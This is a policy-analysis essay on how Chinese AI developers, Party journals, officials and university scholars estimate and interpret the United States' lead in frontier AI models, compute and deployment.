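Early tests by others mostly matched Moonshot's ranking. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 on its main index, compared with 60 for Fable 5, but also flagged a higher rate of invented facts. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.010 on a cybersecurity benchmark where the best models scored about 0.7. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.042 to 0.055, so the two models were effectively tied.

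The American commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3's benchmark scores probably overstated its abilities. He put it at least four months behind the leading closed models, with a median guess of six months. DeepSeek's estimate for V4 was similar but slightly more favorable, at three to six months.

The lag was longer on a less familiar kind of test. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played the board game Risk under a time limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, announced in April, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released 10 to 13 months earlier. One game is a narrow test, but developers are unlikely to have trained models for it, so it is a useful check on scores from well-known benchmarks.

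Such rankings also date quickly. K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's list in July to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot's statement that K3 trailed two American models was accurate for a few weeks, but by September more models were ahead.

### What developers gain by what they say

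Developers have a commercial reason to describe the gap as small. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output, compared with $50 for Fable 5, $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune (2026). At 17 times DeepSeek's price, K3 has to be close to the American models to be worth buying. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also notes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Moonshot's admission that K3 trails two named models may therefore help sell it, because it implies that K3 beats all the others.

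Customers also limit how far a company can exaggerate. Outsiders can test an open-weight model, so a false claim to have overtaken OpenAI might be disproved within a few days. Admitting a small lag makes the rest of the announcement more believable.

Investors mostly push developers in the same direction as customers do. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue of a little over $200 million. Investors were paying for what Moonshot might become, and a widening gap with the United States would be bad news for them.

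Tang, the founder of Zhipu, said in January that China might be falling further behind. He was speaking at an event Zhipu co-hosted, and the company had just sold shares to the public. He might have wanted to lower expectations or to justify heavy spending on research, but his remark is more credible because the founder of a newly listed company would normally gain more by saying that the gap was closing.

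But developers who need chips and official support have a reason to describe the gap as large, since a large gap strengthens their case for both. Tang said that the government might be able to help give researchers more time for innovation, and Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute. Lin, a research leader, may also have been addressing Alibaba's managers, since saying that customers are using up the chips is an argument for setting more aside for research.

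Chinese developers have a motive to complain about a lack of compute, but these complaints are among the better-supported things they say about the gap. American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by Liu, said Chinese developers could not get enough domestic chips to make up the shortfall. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions after K3's launch because it had run short of compute, which meant losing revenue just as demand was highest.

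Chinese developers have another reason to be modest, since boasting of catching up could strengthen the case in Washington for tighter controls. Cai told Guancha.cn that after K3 came out, the measures under discussion there included adding Chinese model companies to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed firms. American agencies were also accusing several of these companies of distillation. Moonshot does not seem to have worried much about the risk of tighter controls, since it called its launch post "Open Frontier Intelligence".

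## What officials and Party journals say

Chinese leaders rarely estimate the American lead in their public statements on AI. Writers in Party journals go further, but they tend to describe the gap as "narrowing" rather than give a score or a number of months, as a developer would. A May 2026 essay by Yu Xiaohui, then president of CAICT, is a partial exception. His figures imply that Chinese teams are roughly one to four months behind on key technologies, which is somewhat less than DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag.

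### Yu Xiaohui on catching up

*准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026) appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Yu used to run one of the main institutes assessing American AI. He now helps make policy on it as a vice-minister of industry and information technology, a post to which the State Council appointed him in September, Xinhua reported.

Yu writes that early AI models took years to improve, and that a standard system for recognising objects in pictures went two years between upgrades. CAICT's monitoring suggests that since 2024 the leading models' update cycle has shrunk from months to weeks. Yu concludes from this faster pace that leading Chinese companies and research teams can often match and overtake others on key technologies within one or two cycles.

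In this account of current trends, Yu never names the United States or any American company. Readers have to work out for themselves whom the Chinese teams are catching, though there are few other candidates. He also doesn't say how many weeks a cycle takes, so the lag depends on what one assumes:

time lag = cycles needed to catch up × length of a cycle

| Length of a cycle | Lag if catching up takes one cycle | Lag if it takes two |
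|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks (nearly 4 months) |
| 12 weeks | 12 weeks (nearly 3 months) | 24 weeks (5.5 months) |

DeepSeek said in April that its V4 model was about three to six months behind the best models. Two cycles would take that long if each lasted 6.5 to 13 weeks. Judging by OpenAI's version numbers, the lower end seems realistic, since the company went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 by mid-July 2026, or four steps in about seven months. At seven or eight weeks a step, Yu's one or two cycles come to roughly two to three and a half months, which is somewhat optimistic.

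A lag measured in time can shrink even when the country that is behind has not caught up. Suppose new models used to appear every six months and Chinese teams were two models behind, a lag of a year. If new models now appear every six weeks and the teams are still two behind, the lag is only 12 weeks. If each new model brings as big an improvement as before, the gap in scores is also unchanged.

Yu's claim also seems to conflict with tests by his own institute, CAICT, which in December 2025 found leading Chinese models clearly behind in reasoning. Yu doesn't mention this result when he writes about catching up. Both can be true, because Yu is writing about technologies and CAICT was testing whole models, and a team can copy every new method within two cycles and still never have the best model. In February 2025, for example, voters on the Arena website barely preferred OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1,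 so DeepSeek had evidently learned how to build a model that reasons at length. Ten months later CAICT still found Chinese models clearly behind, presumably because the American companies had kept improving their own.

### Scaling and efficiency

Whether American companies can stay ahead by spending more depends on scaling, the tendency of models to improve as developers use more compute, data and parameters. Yu thinks scaling still works overall, but that each extra unit of input now brings a smaller gain, so efficiency matters more. His example is DeepSeek, which he credits with reaching top performance at low cost through open-source engineering.

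Diminishing returns do not mean that scaling is failing. Researchers usually describe it with a formula in which returns diminish from the start:

avoidable error = k × compute^(−b)

Researchers estimate the constants k and b from experiments. If b is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable error by about 11%. The next 11% cut requires another tenfold increase, so it costs far more. A company can reasonably pay for it if customers value the last few correct answers highly, as Tencent's Yao Shunyu said American businesses do.

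Alibaba's Lin Junyang thought American compute might exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100. By the same formula, with b at 0.05 and equally efficient methods, American models would have roughly 11% to 21% less avoidable error. To cancel that advantage, Chinese developers would need methods 10 to 100 times as efficient as the American ones, and would have to stop American companies from copying them. Preventing copying would be hard for companies that publish their methods and release their models.

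Yu is slightly more favourable to scaling than CAICT, which doubted in its January survey that larger models would bring a fundamental change in the short term. The two positions are compatible, since performance can rise steadily without a sudden leap, but a ministry could draw different lessons from them. If larger models still bring worthwhile gains, a shortage of chips is a serious handicap, while if they mostly don't, China can wait for its own chips to improve.

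Yang Jianlei (2026), in *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势*, an article for *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Hongqi Wengao*, described the underlying contest as one of turning electricity and computing power into intelligence efficiently. He argued that foreign restrictions and strong demand at home could free China from the West's "brute-force aesthetics" (暴力美学), by which he meant piling up computing power and electricity. This might happen, but China's shortage of Nvidia's best chips gives Yang more reason to hope for it.

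DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may disagree with the officials who cite his company as proof that efficiency can replace scale. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site Huxiu published what it said was a circulating transcript of a talk he gave to investors on 20 May, five days after *Qiushi* put Yu's essay online. According to Huxiu's summary, Liang believed in scaling and said DeepSeek lacked the compute to reach the limits of scaling. He put the company's supply at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, an order of magnitude below the leading American level. CAICT's figure for xAI's Colossus cluster, 230,000 chips, is more than 11 times as large.

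The transcript may not be accurate. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, Huxiu had no recording to check it against, and someone had used AI to tidy up the speech-recognition output. But DeepSeek had also blamed a shortage of compute in its December technical report.

Falling prices are another part of the official argument. Yu writes that the cost of running mainstream models has fallen 99% per token in three years, and that cheaper tokens have brought wider use and higher revenue. The economist Li Xunlei (2026), in *AI科技革命是一轮长达50年的大周期*, puts the fall at about 50% a year, or 87.5% over three years, which would leave tokens 12.5 times as expensive as Yu's figure would. The two estimates may cover different models or different kinds of use. American developers' costs have fallen too, so cheap tokens alone don't show that China has gained on them.

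Party authors also compare electricity supplies, because China does better on power than on chips. Yang puts the power system first among China's strengths in AI. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), an essay for a reading club popular with officials, Zhou Li wrote that the industry generally thinks the hard limit on growth has moved from chips to electricity. That may be true of American companies, which can buy the chips but then have to find the power. Lin and Liang would probably say it isn't true of their companies, which run out of chips first.

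### The survey by Qiushi and CCID

Two weeks before Yu's essay, *Qiushi* published a survey of the Chinese AI industry by its economics editors and the ministry institute CCID. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) wrote that China had entered the first tier of AI development and had a chance to move from keeping pace with the leaders to leading. They said the gap with the best international work in model performance, training efficiency and multimodal processing was "continuously narrowing", and that China was level or ahead in some fields. They gave no figures for the gap in any of these areas.

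They visited sites and asked questions. At one laboratory they saw researchers use a technique in which a model criticises its own answers, and reported that the model's accuracy on hard programming problems had risen a great deal. A heavy-equipment maker in Shandong had cut production planning for a new item from weeks to less than 72 hours. Visits like these can reveal a lot about how Chinese factories use AI, but they can't show how far ahead OpenAI is without evidence from the American side.

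In the survey's only direct comparison with an American model, Guo and colleagues call DeepSeek V4 comparable to the top international models at less than 1% of GPT-5.5's price. This claim, published in a Party journal, is stronger than DeepSeek's own, since the company had admitted that V4 trailed the best models.

The price comparison also looks doubtful, at least for V4 as a whole. *Fortune* later gave V4's price as $0.87 per million output tokens. For that to be under 1% of GPT-5.5's price, OpenAI would have to charge more than $87, well above the $50 Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5. Guo and colleagues don't say which version of V4 or which rate they used. They may have used a cheaper version or the lower rate for input, or prices may have changed before *Fortune*'s report.

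Guo and colleagues also cite open-source models as evidence of technical strength. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide open-source downloads in 2025, and eight of the top ten were Chinese according to a recent count that the paper doesn't name. These are real achievements, but such rankings leave out closed American models, and Zhipu's Tang Jie had warned in January against taking comfort from the rankings.

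The state press often presents the difference between open and closed models as a moral one. China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) described closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as a way to build technical barriers and keep the benefits of AI for a few companies. Guo and colleagues similarly credit DeepSeek with breaking the technological monopoly of a few giants. Both criticisms may be fair, but they concern how American companies do business rather than how capable they are. If anything, the charge of monopoly implies that these companies had technology others couldn't easily match.

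According to Guo and colleagues, China had 42 computing clusters with at least 10,000 chips each in the first quarter of 2026, and a national total of 1,882 exaflops of computing power. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) Xinhua reported a speech in which Yu, by then a vice-minister, said the total had reached 2,185 exaflops by 23 September. It grew 16% in roughly six months, or about 35% a year.

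Guo and colleagues describe this capacity as among the largest in the world but give no American total for comparison. An estimate by the economist Luo Zhiheng, cited by Caixin, would also put China near the top, but with one-fifth of American capacity. An official can therefore say truthfully that China is among the world leaders in computing power even though its gap with the United States is still very large.

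Guo and colleagues end their account of the industry's strengths by saying that whoever has the most varied uses for AI and the closest ties between AI and industry will hold the initiative. This measure of success favours China, which has more factories than any other country. A country could lead by *Qiushi*'s standard even if its frontier models were six months behind.

### Xi Jinping and the ministries

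Xi Jinping's statements are much less specific. In talks with President Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, he called China and the United States "major countries in AI" and said they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also called for more talks on AI's risks and benefits, joint work to prevent its misuse, and human control over the technology.

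The phrase "major countries in AI" puts the two countries in the same class without ranking them. At the welcome ceremony that morning, Xi said that competition between them should be a race in which each side chases the other, not a fight that one must lose, according to the full text of his speech. He was speaking of the whole relationship, and the image doesn't show which country is ahead. Saying that China was behind would have weakened his position in the talks, and saying that it had caught up would have helped Americans who want tighter export controls.

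Xi's mention of guarding against each other presumably refers to American restrictions on chips and models, which matter to China because it still wants American technology. In March he had told legislators from Jiangsu province that China should cooperate internationally in science and technology and also remain independent and self-reliant, according to *People's Daily*. Both points fit a country that has fallen behind in something important, but Xi has talked about technology this way for years, so his remarks are weak evidence about the state of AI in 2026.

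The two governments used different terms for AI when describing the September talks. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency Sputnik, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But in Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, both presidents speak of *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. A China Economic Net commentary a week later used the same term when describing the new dialogue and a channel to discuss AI incidents. The White House applied "super intelligence" to the whole technology, so the phrase doesn't imply that either side thinks American models have become superintelligent.

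Ministers mostly talk about Chinese industry. In his September speech, Yu said the 2026–2030 five-year plan covers a key period for strengthening the telecoms industry's competitive advantages and leading position. He urged companies to anticipate how AI would change communications networks. Xinhua's report of the speech mentions no foreign country.

When Chinese ministries do discuss American AI, it is often to answer an accusation or to warn of a threat. The commerce ministry and the embassy in Washington, which reports to the foreign ministry, rejected the distillation charges, and the minister of state security warned of cognitive warfare. None of them said how good American models were, and they didn't need to, because neither a denial nor a warning depends on the size of the lead.

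Chinese writers pay some attention to American military use of AI, where a model's practical use to soldiers matters more than its score. Zhou cited foreign media reports that American forces had used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. He also pointed out that the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic, among other leading companies, a "supply-chain risk", and he took this as a sign of a deep conflict within the American government over who controls AI. He did not discuss how accurate the targeting was or how much it depended on a frontier model. His judgement is therefore mainly political, and because it relies on foreign news reports, it adds no independent evidence of American military ability.

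Zhou was more specific and more selective about civilian models. He listed tests on which Chinese models had done well and concluded that the frontier gap was still narrowing. On one of them, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 and beat Anthropic's Mythos 5. He also wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models on Artificial Analysis's list, but it had fallen to ninth by the time his essay appeared on 23 September.

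### Who publishes, and what they have to affirm

These articles usually come from people in senior posts. Yu was president of CAICT and its deputy Party secretary, and the *Qiushi* survey came from the journal's staff and a ministry institute. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, featured Miao Wei, a former industry minister, in March 2026 (Tracking People's Daily, *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance*, 2026). A year earlier it had published Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. These writers are well informed, but they also represent institutions, so a careless remark about Chinese weakness would reflect on others as well as themselves.

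Scientists can also reach leaders through lectures, and the text of a lecture sometimes becomes public. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, spoke on AI to the Standing Committee of China's legislature, and DigiChina published a translation, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Outsiders can therefore read what the expert said, which they cannot do for the Politburo's sessions on AI.

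Most Party articles on AI open by citing Xi or the Party leadership. Gao, in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the importance the Party's Central Committee has attached to AI. Yu's first paragraph mentions Xi's instructions, the two Politburo study sessions on AI, and a Central Committee decision to promote its use throughout the economy. Guo and colleagues quote Xi's comparison of AI to the goose that leads the flock. Even Xu, in a Bank of China note, quotes him twice in the first paragraph. These passages show which policy the author supports, but nearly everyone writes them, so they reveal almost nothing about what the author thinks of American models.

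Official wording also spreads from one article to another. Gu Yekai (2026) wrote in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, a September article in *People's Daily*, that models now improve in cycles of weeks, have trillions of parameters and are moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution". All three points and both quoted phrases had appeared in Yu's essay in May, but Gu did not mention him. The two articles are not separate judgements, because both rely on CAICT's monitoring.

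In May 2025 the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) sent its Party branches a monthly study guide for staff and students. It listed Xi's remarks at the Politburo's session on AI as required reading and Gao's article as optional. Texts for this audience have to teach the official line as well as inform, which may be another reason they contain so few numbers.

### Where admissions of weakness appear

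Party journals usually discuss China's strengths before its weaknesses. The *Qiushi* and CCID survey covers the industry's progress first and then its problems. Yang lists five strengths (electricity, a complete industrial system, varied uses, data, and state coordination), then concedes that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips, that foreign companies dominate the main deep learning software frameworks, and that China has too few people in basic research.

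Yang's most serious admission is that Chinese researchers have grown used to improving on approaches that others pioneered, and that the West produced most of the central theories and breakthroughs from deep learning to large models. Tencent's Yao said much the same about Chinese research culture in January. Yang then gives readers a reason for confidence by arguing that outside pressure can stimulate innovation.

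Acknowledgments of the American lead can also appear in statements about China's progress. In *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation*, Wang (2026) reported for *China Daily* that economists saw China catching up rapidly and doing well at putting AI to use in factories and services. The same sentence first acknowledges that the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI research, large-scale models and computing power".

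Chinese officials often divide technological competition into following (*genpao*, 跟跑), running alongside (*bingpao*, 并跑) and leading (*lingpao*, 领跑). In April, Guo and colleagues wrote that China was about to move from running alongside to leading. In June, Yang wrote that it still had to get from following to leading. In September, *Qiushi* introduced an article by Chen Kaihua on AI in scientific research with the question of how China could achieve "asymmetric catching up and overtaking", which implies that it is behind. The three articles cover different subjects (the whole industry, basic theory and laboratory science), so they don't flatly contradict each other, but they show that the Party press has no agreed answer to how far China has come.

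State media can also avoid discussing American progress by questioning how AI is measured. In one essay, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, drew on foreign visitors' reports to argue that Chinese AI was overturning what the visitors had long believed. It described "ample compute or constrained resources" as one of the simple variables outsiders once used to judge a country's AI, according to a translation by Sinocism, an American newsletter on China. Chinese developers still cite compute when they explain why they are behind.

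Writers outside the Party press can be more direct. On 2 December 2026, Li, a columnist on the Chinese portal Sina's financial site, wrote that China still had "a certain gap" with the United States in computing power and models, but added that the gap would motivate China to develop AI further.

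## How university scholars interpret the American lead

Chinese university scholars are freer than Party writers to say that the United States leads in AI, and several say so plainly. They disagree about how much the lead matters and how long it will last. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that the two countries are following different paths. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that they now compete to spread AI faster as well as to build the best model. Other scholars worry that the lead could become permanent, or that American investors are paying too much for it. None of them tested an American model, and most of their evidence about American capability comes from American sources.

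### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu's essay appeared in June 2026 in the collection that Xiao and colleagues published at Tsinghua University, and in English as *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). It describes a dispute over how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some researchers think AGI requires a new understanding of intelligence itself, while many companies expect to reach it by training larger models with more data and chips. Lu illustrates the dispute with the disagreement about large models between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

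Lu thinks both camps underrate the role of governments by assuming that technology and profit drive progress and that the state merely supports or regulates it. But AGI is very expensive to develop, nobody knows which method will work or when, and its effects would reach far beyond the companies that build it. A market left to itself could also commit too early to one method. Governments therefore have to keep the search affordable and politically acceptable. Lu thinks Washington and Beijing have found different ways to do this, which he calls the "model-centred path" (模型中心道路) and the "general infrastructure path" (通用基础设施道路) respectively.

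| | American path | Chinese path |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Push the best models as far as possible | Spread AI through the economy and public services |
| Main actors | A few large companies | The state as coordinator, with many industries |
| Strengths | Fast breakthroughs and global influence | Stability and control |
| Risks | Dependence on one method, disputes over concentrated power, little room to change course | Rising coordination costs, uncertain pace of breakthroughs |

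Lu says neither path is simply better. But being stuck with one method would seriously damage the American effort only if that method stopped working, while the Chinese risk of slow breakthroughs looks much like the lag that DeepSeek and Moonshot already admit to.

Lu's evidence consists of policy documents, and he reads some of the American ones too generously. He dates systematic American planning for AGI to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report. But that report accepted the experts' view that general AI was at least decades away, and said long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy. Lu also describes the Stargate data-centre project as the means of carrying out a January 2025 executive order, but OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate as a private venture, a week after President Biden signed the order.

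Lu writes that Chinese strategy documents have not explicitly put forward the concept of AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo did call for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the term Lu uses for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI. Lu's contrast flatters China, but it has support outside the country. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts an American obsession with AGI with the several races China is running.

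Lu's account describes governments better than companies. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot all compete at the frontier, and Zhipu and Tsinghua named their January meeting AGI-Next. These developers mostly blame their lag on a shortage of compute, which Lu does not list among the reasons for China's path. He says that each country chose rationally under its own constraints, but a reader could easily conclude that China trails because it had different goals.

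### "Locking in" the gap

Lu had taken a more combative view the year before in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, written with Cai Yue (2025). Lu and Cai argued that Chinese progress had changed Washington's goal. They said the United States could be content to stay in front while its models were a generation ahead. Once the two countries' models performed about equally well, a small lead no longer felt safe, so the Trump administration moved from "keeping ahead" (继续领先) to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距). Lu and Cai cited controls on chips and cloud computing, visa restrictions and pressure on allies.

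The two scholars in effect treat American restrictions as evidence of Chinese success. This inference is weak because a country may also restrict a rival that is far behind. The United States introduced its main controls on advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and when China had no comparable model.

Lu and Cai Yue give little direct evidence about the models. They write that DeepSeek-R1 approached or beat leading Western models at one-twentieth of GPT-4's training cost, but they cite a Chinese law article about moving data across borders. They name GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 as signs of American leadership, though newer models had replaced both by the time they revised the article in September 2025. They also credit the Trump administration with tightening "Buy American" rules in February 2024, when Biden was president. Their account of the direction of American policy may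 still be right, but the article is a poor source on the size of the American lead.

In 2025 Lu and Cai Yue presented open-source development as China's most practical way to "change lanes and overtake" (换道超车). By June 2026 Lu described two paths with no simple ranking between them. He may have lowered his expectations, or he may have adapted to his audience, since the Tsinghua collection was meant to encourage cooperation with the United States.

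### Cai Cuihong on diffusion

In an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong accepts that Chinese models trail the best American ones but argues that competition is moving from "scarcity" to "diffusion". When only a few companies could build a good model, the main contest was over how capable the best models could be. Now that good models spread quickly, countries also compete over how fast AI spreads, how widely people use it and whose technology other countries build on.

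Cai describes the contests as simultaneous and does not dismiss the frontier. Later in the interview, she says that chips, compute, data and military uses of AI remain scarce. When the interviewer suggests that America concentrates on frontier models and China on applications, she calls that "an excessively binary framing". Her view that the two countries are converging usefully corrects Lu's neater contrast. She sees the United States working on power grids and industrial uses while China strengthens its basic research, chips and frontier models.

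Cai lists four American constraints. Power stations and grids take years to build, while chips and models change in months. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips but depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its most advanced ones, and China has a strong position in rare earths and some other minerals. Uncertainty over visas may discourage foreign researchers from staying. And nobody knows whether the huge investment will bring steady profits.

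Cai's list of Chinese weaknesses is at least as long. Advanced chips come first, including their manufacture, memory, packaging and software. Hospitals, factories and laboratories hold plenty of data, but they record it to different standards and have trouble sharing it. China also lacks enough specialists in chip design and basic algorithms. Cai says many uses of AI in China work but are not yet reliable, even though applications are supposedly the country's great strength. Foreign customers may also distrust Chinese models.

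Cai also disagrees with the common claim in the Party press that American pressure will make China stronger. She says it might, but that the effect "is not automatic". She expects higher costs at first, then more domestic substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese companies respond by duplicating one another's work or making poor substitutes, pressure could entrench the gap. She thinks Washington should fear a different outcome, in which China stops chasing closed American models and competes instead to lead a worldwide open-source ecosystem.

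Cai cites other researchers' figures on American capability. In the interview she relies on Stanford's AI Index, though she qualifies its 23-fold investment ratio. Her 2025 article *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* asks whether AI makes war between a rising power and an established one more likely. It cites Stanford for the gap in model performance and a US Federal Reserve paper for the gap in computing power. The Federal Reserve paper put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%.

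Those shares are almost identical to the 75% and 15% that Caixin Global attributed to the economist Luo Zhiheng. Epoch AI had published the same two figures in 2025, for a dataset that it estimated covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing clusters. Luo and the Federal Reserve probably both drew on that dataset, so the similar figures given by a Fudan professor, a Chinese broker and the American central bank may all come from one incomplete count.

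In the same article, Cai argues that mutual dependence limits how far either country can push the other. American companies need Asian factories and Chinese customers, and Chinese developers need American chips and software. She calls this "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争). But the dependence is unequal. By her own figures, the United States and its allies control more than 90% of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, so in AI at least, a complete break would probably hurt China sooner.

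### Does diffusion matter more than the frontier?

Cai's argument has a stronger version, popular with Chinese commentators, in which spreading AI widely matters more than having the best model. For that to be true, slightly weaker models would have to be good enough for most work, and China would have to put them to use faster than the United States does. As a rough approximation:

gain to the economy = share of work that uses AI × improvement in that work

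How much a country gains from AI depends on both how widely it uses the models and how much they improve its work. In a hypothetical example, one country uses the best models in 20% of its work and improves that work by 30%, for a total gain of 6%. Another uses weaker models in 40% of its work and improves that work by 20%, for a gain of 8%. If the best models improved work by 50% instead, the first country would gain 10% and come out ahead.

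None of these scholars offers the data needed to test the argument fairly. A fair test would follow similar Chinese and American factories, hospitals and software companies for several years, measuring how much of their work used AI and how much more each worker produced. The argument would have strong support if Chinese firms with second-best models gained as much as American firms with the best ones, and more of the Chinese firms used AI. Yao Xu and colleagues, also at Fudan, describe the United States as "strong in the laboratory, weak in deployment" (实验室强、落地弱) in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a July 2026 report on AI governance trends, but they cite no source for this description.

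Another Fudan publication from that month comes closer to a measurement, but its method determines much of the result. Chen Zhimin, Gao Qiqi and colleagues scored 40 economies on 37 indicators for *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, the governance index in which China ranked second. Capability, responsibility, inclusion (how widely countries share AI's benefits) and sustainability each count for a quarter of the total score.

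| Dimension | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 95.9 | 56 to 78 |
| Responsibility | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Inclusion | 60.4 | 75.1 |
| Sustainability | about 76.5 | 54.5 to 76.5 |
| Overall | 77.5 | 71.4 |

The American sustainability score can be calculated from the other figures. The ranges for China also rely on its capability score being below its responsibility score and its sustainability score being below the American one. The capability gap is at least 18 points, compared with only 6.1 overall.

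The weights of individual indicators are even odder. The number of languages a country's leading models support counts for 1/36 of the total, more than the power of its AI computing clusters, which counts for 1/48. None of the 11 capability indicators measures how well a model performs. The indicator that comes closest to measuring use multiplies the share of people who use AI, taken from a 2025 survey, by population, which favors China because of its large population.

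Chen, Gao and colleagues openly explain why their index gives weight to inclusion. They say that developed countries tend to rank others by capability because they lead in it, and that inclusion matters more to poorer countries. This is a reasonable choice for an index of governance, but a Chinese institute has an equally natural reason to make it, since China ranks first in the world on inclusion.

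Some evidence also indicates that having the most advanced model matters in itself. Yao Xu and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software during its first month of restricted testing. A country that gets a comparable model six months after a rival may spend those months unaware of weaknesses the rival knows about. Using weaker models in more factories would not solve this problem. American companies' willingness to pay far more for Claude than for DeepSeek also suggests that some buyers highly value the last part of the improvement.

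On present evidence, the stronger claim is a hypothesis, and a convenient one for China, which is behind. But it is more than a consolation, because American analysts, who have no need for one, make similar arguments. Cai also makes the claim less comforting by doubting the quality of many Chinese applications.

### AGI and a decisive lead

The importance of a few months' lead depends partly on what the leader is about to reach. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin disputed the view, common in Washington, that the first country to build AGI will use it to build still better AI and pull away from everyone else. The interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, contrasts this view with the example of electricity, which changed every economy without producing an obvious national winner.

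Chinese scholars take AGI seriously but mostly do not describe it as a finish line. Chen, Gao and colleagues open their index by saying that AGI is approaching, citing predictions by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it could arrive in 2026 or 2027. They say that some people regard Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as early versions of it. They think AGI will probably arrive gradually, and they worry that society will adapt too slowly. They name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies with the most concentrated resources. No Chinese company is on the list, which is a fairly clear admission that American companies are closest to AGI.

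Yao Xu and colleagues, at the same centre, were more doubtful that month. They place current AI on the third of OpenAI's five levels, "agents", and say it is still limited to tasks in particular fields, though this already seemed dated given their own account of Mythos. They report that American executives' forecasts for AGI range from two or three years to between five and eight, while LeCun and Yoshua Bengio doubt that it is necessarily the next stage. They fear that without an agreed test for AGI, governments could fail to notice its arrival, or could tighten the rules too early and lose the benefits. Lu thinks it remains very uncertain whether AGI will ever be achieved.

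Even if progress is gradual and no single day decides the contest, a lead could become hard to reverse. Yao Xu and colleagues say the concentration of compute will, in the long run, lock the advantage into the hands of very few. They may count China among those few. In the same report, they call the gap between American and Chinese models effectively closed, citing Stanford's figure of 2.7%. Both statements can be true only if compute matters much more in the future than it did in early 2026.

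Qi Haotian of Peking University describes how a lead in AI could become decisive in war. In his essay for Xiao and colleagues, he writes that AI could make it easier for the stronger side to find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. In this example, a lead could be dangerous even if it lasted only as long as a crisis. Qi does not say that the United States is close to such a lead, and he does not estimate either country's military AI capabilities.

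Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues the opposite from the American side. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and argues that rivals can and will copy AGI too. That is a good argument against a permanent lead, but a four-year lag in AI would be enormous.

### A bubble or a lasting advantage

Shen Yan, an economist at Peking University, is less impressed by the American boom. Shen (2026) argues in *Three warnings of the U.S.’s AI predicament* that AI spending has outpaced its returns, that data centres are straining the power grid, and that AI threatens entry-level jobs. She points to deals in which OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and others pass money among themselves, and she warns China against "capital bubbles" and "technological myths".

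Shen doubts the profits from AI, but she says the technology is still improving exponentially. Her evidence is American and mostly second-hand, beginning with a *Wall Street Journal* podcast. She cites a 2025 MIT report as finding that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had failed. The researchers looked for a measurable effect on profits, which a useful tool may not produce within a few months. The companies were also using much weaker models than those on sale by late 2026.

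Her electricity figure seems to contain a slip, at least in the English translation, which has American data centres using 133% of their 2024 electricity by 2030, an increase of only a third. The International Energy Agency projected that their use would more than double, rising by about 130%. The correct figure considerably strengthens her point about the grid.

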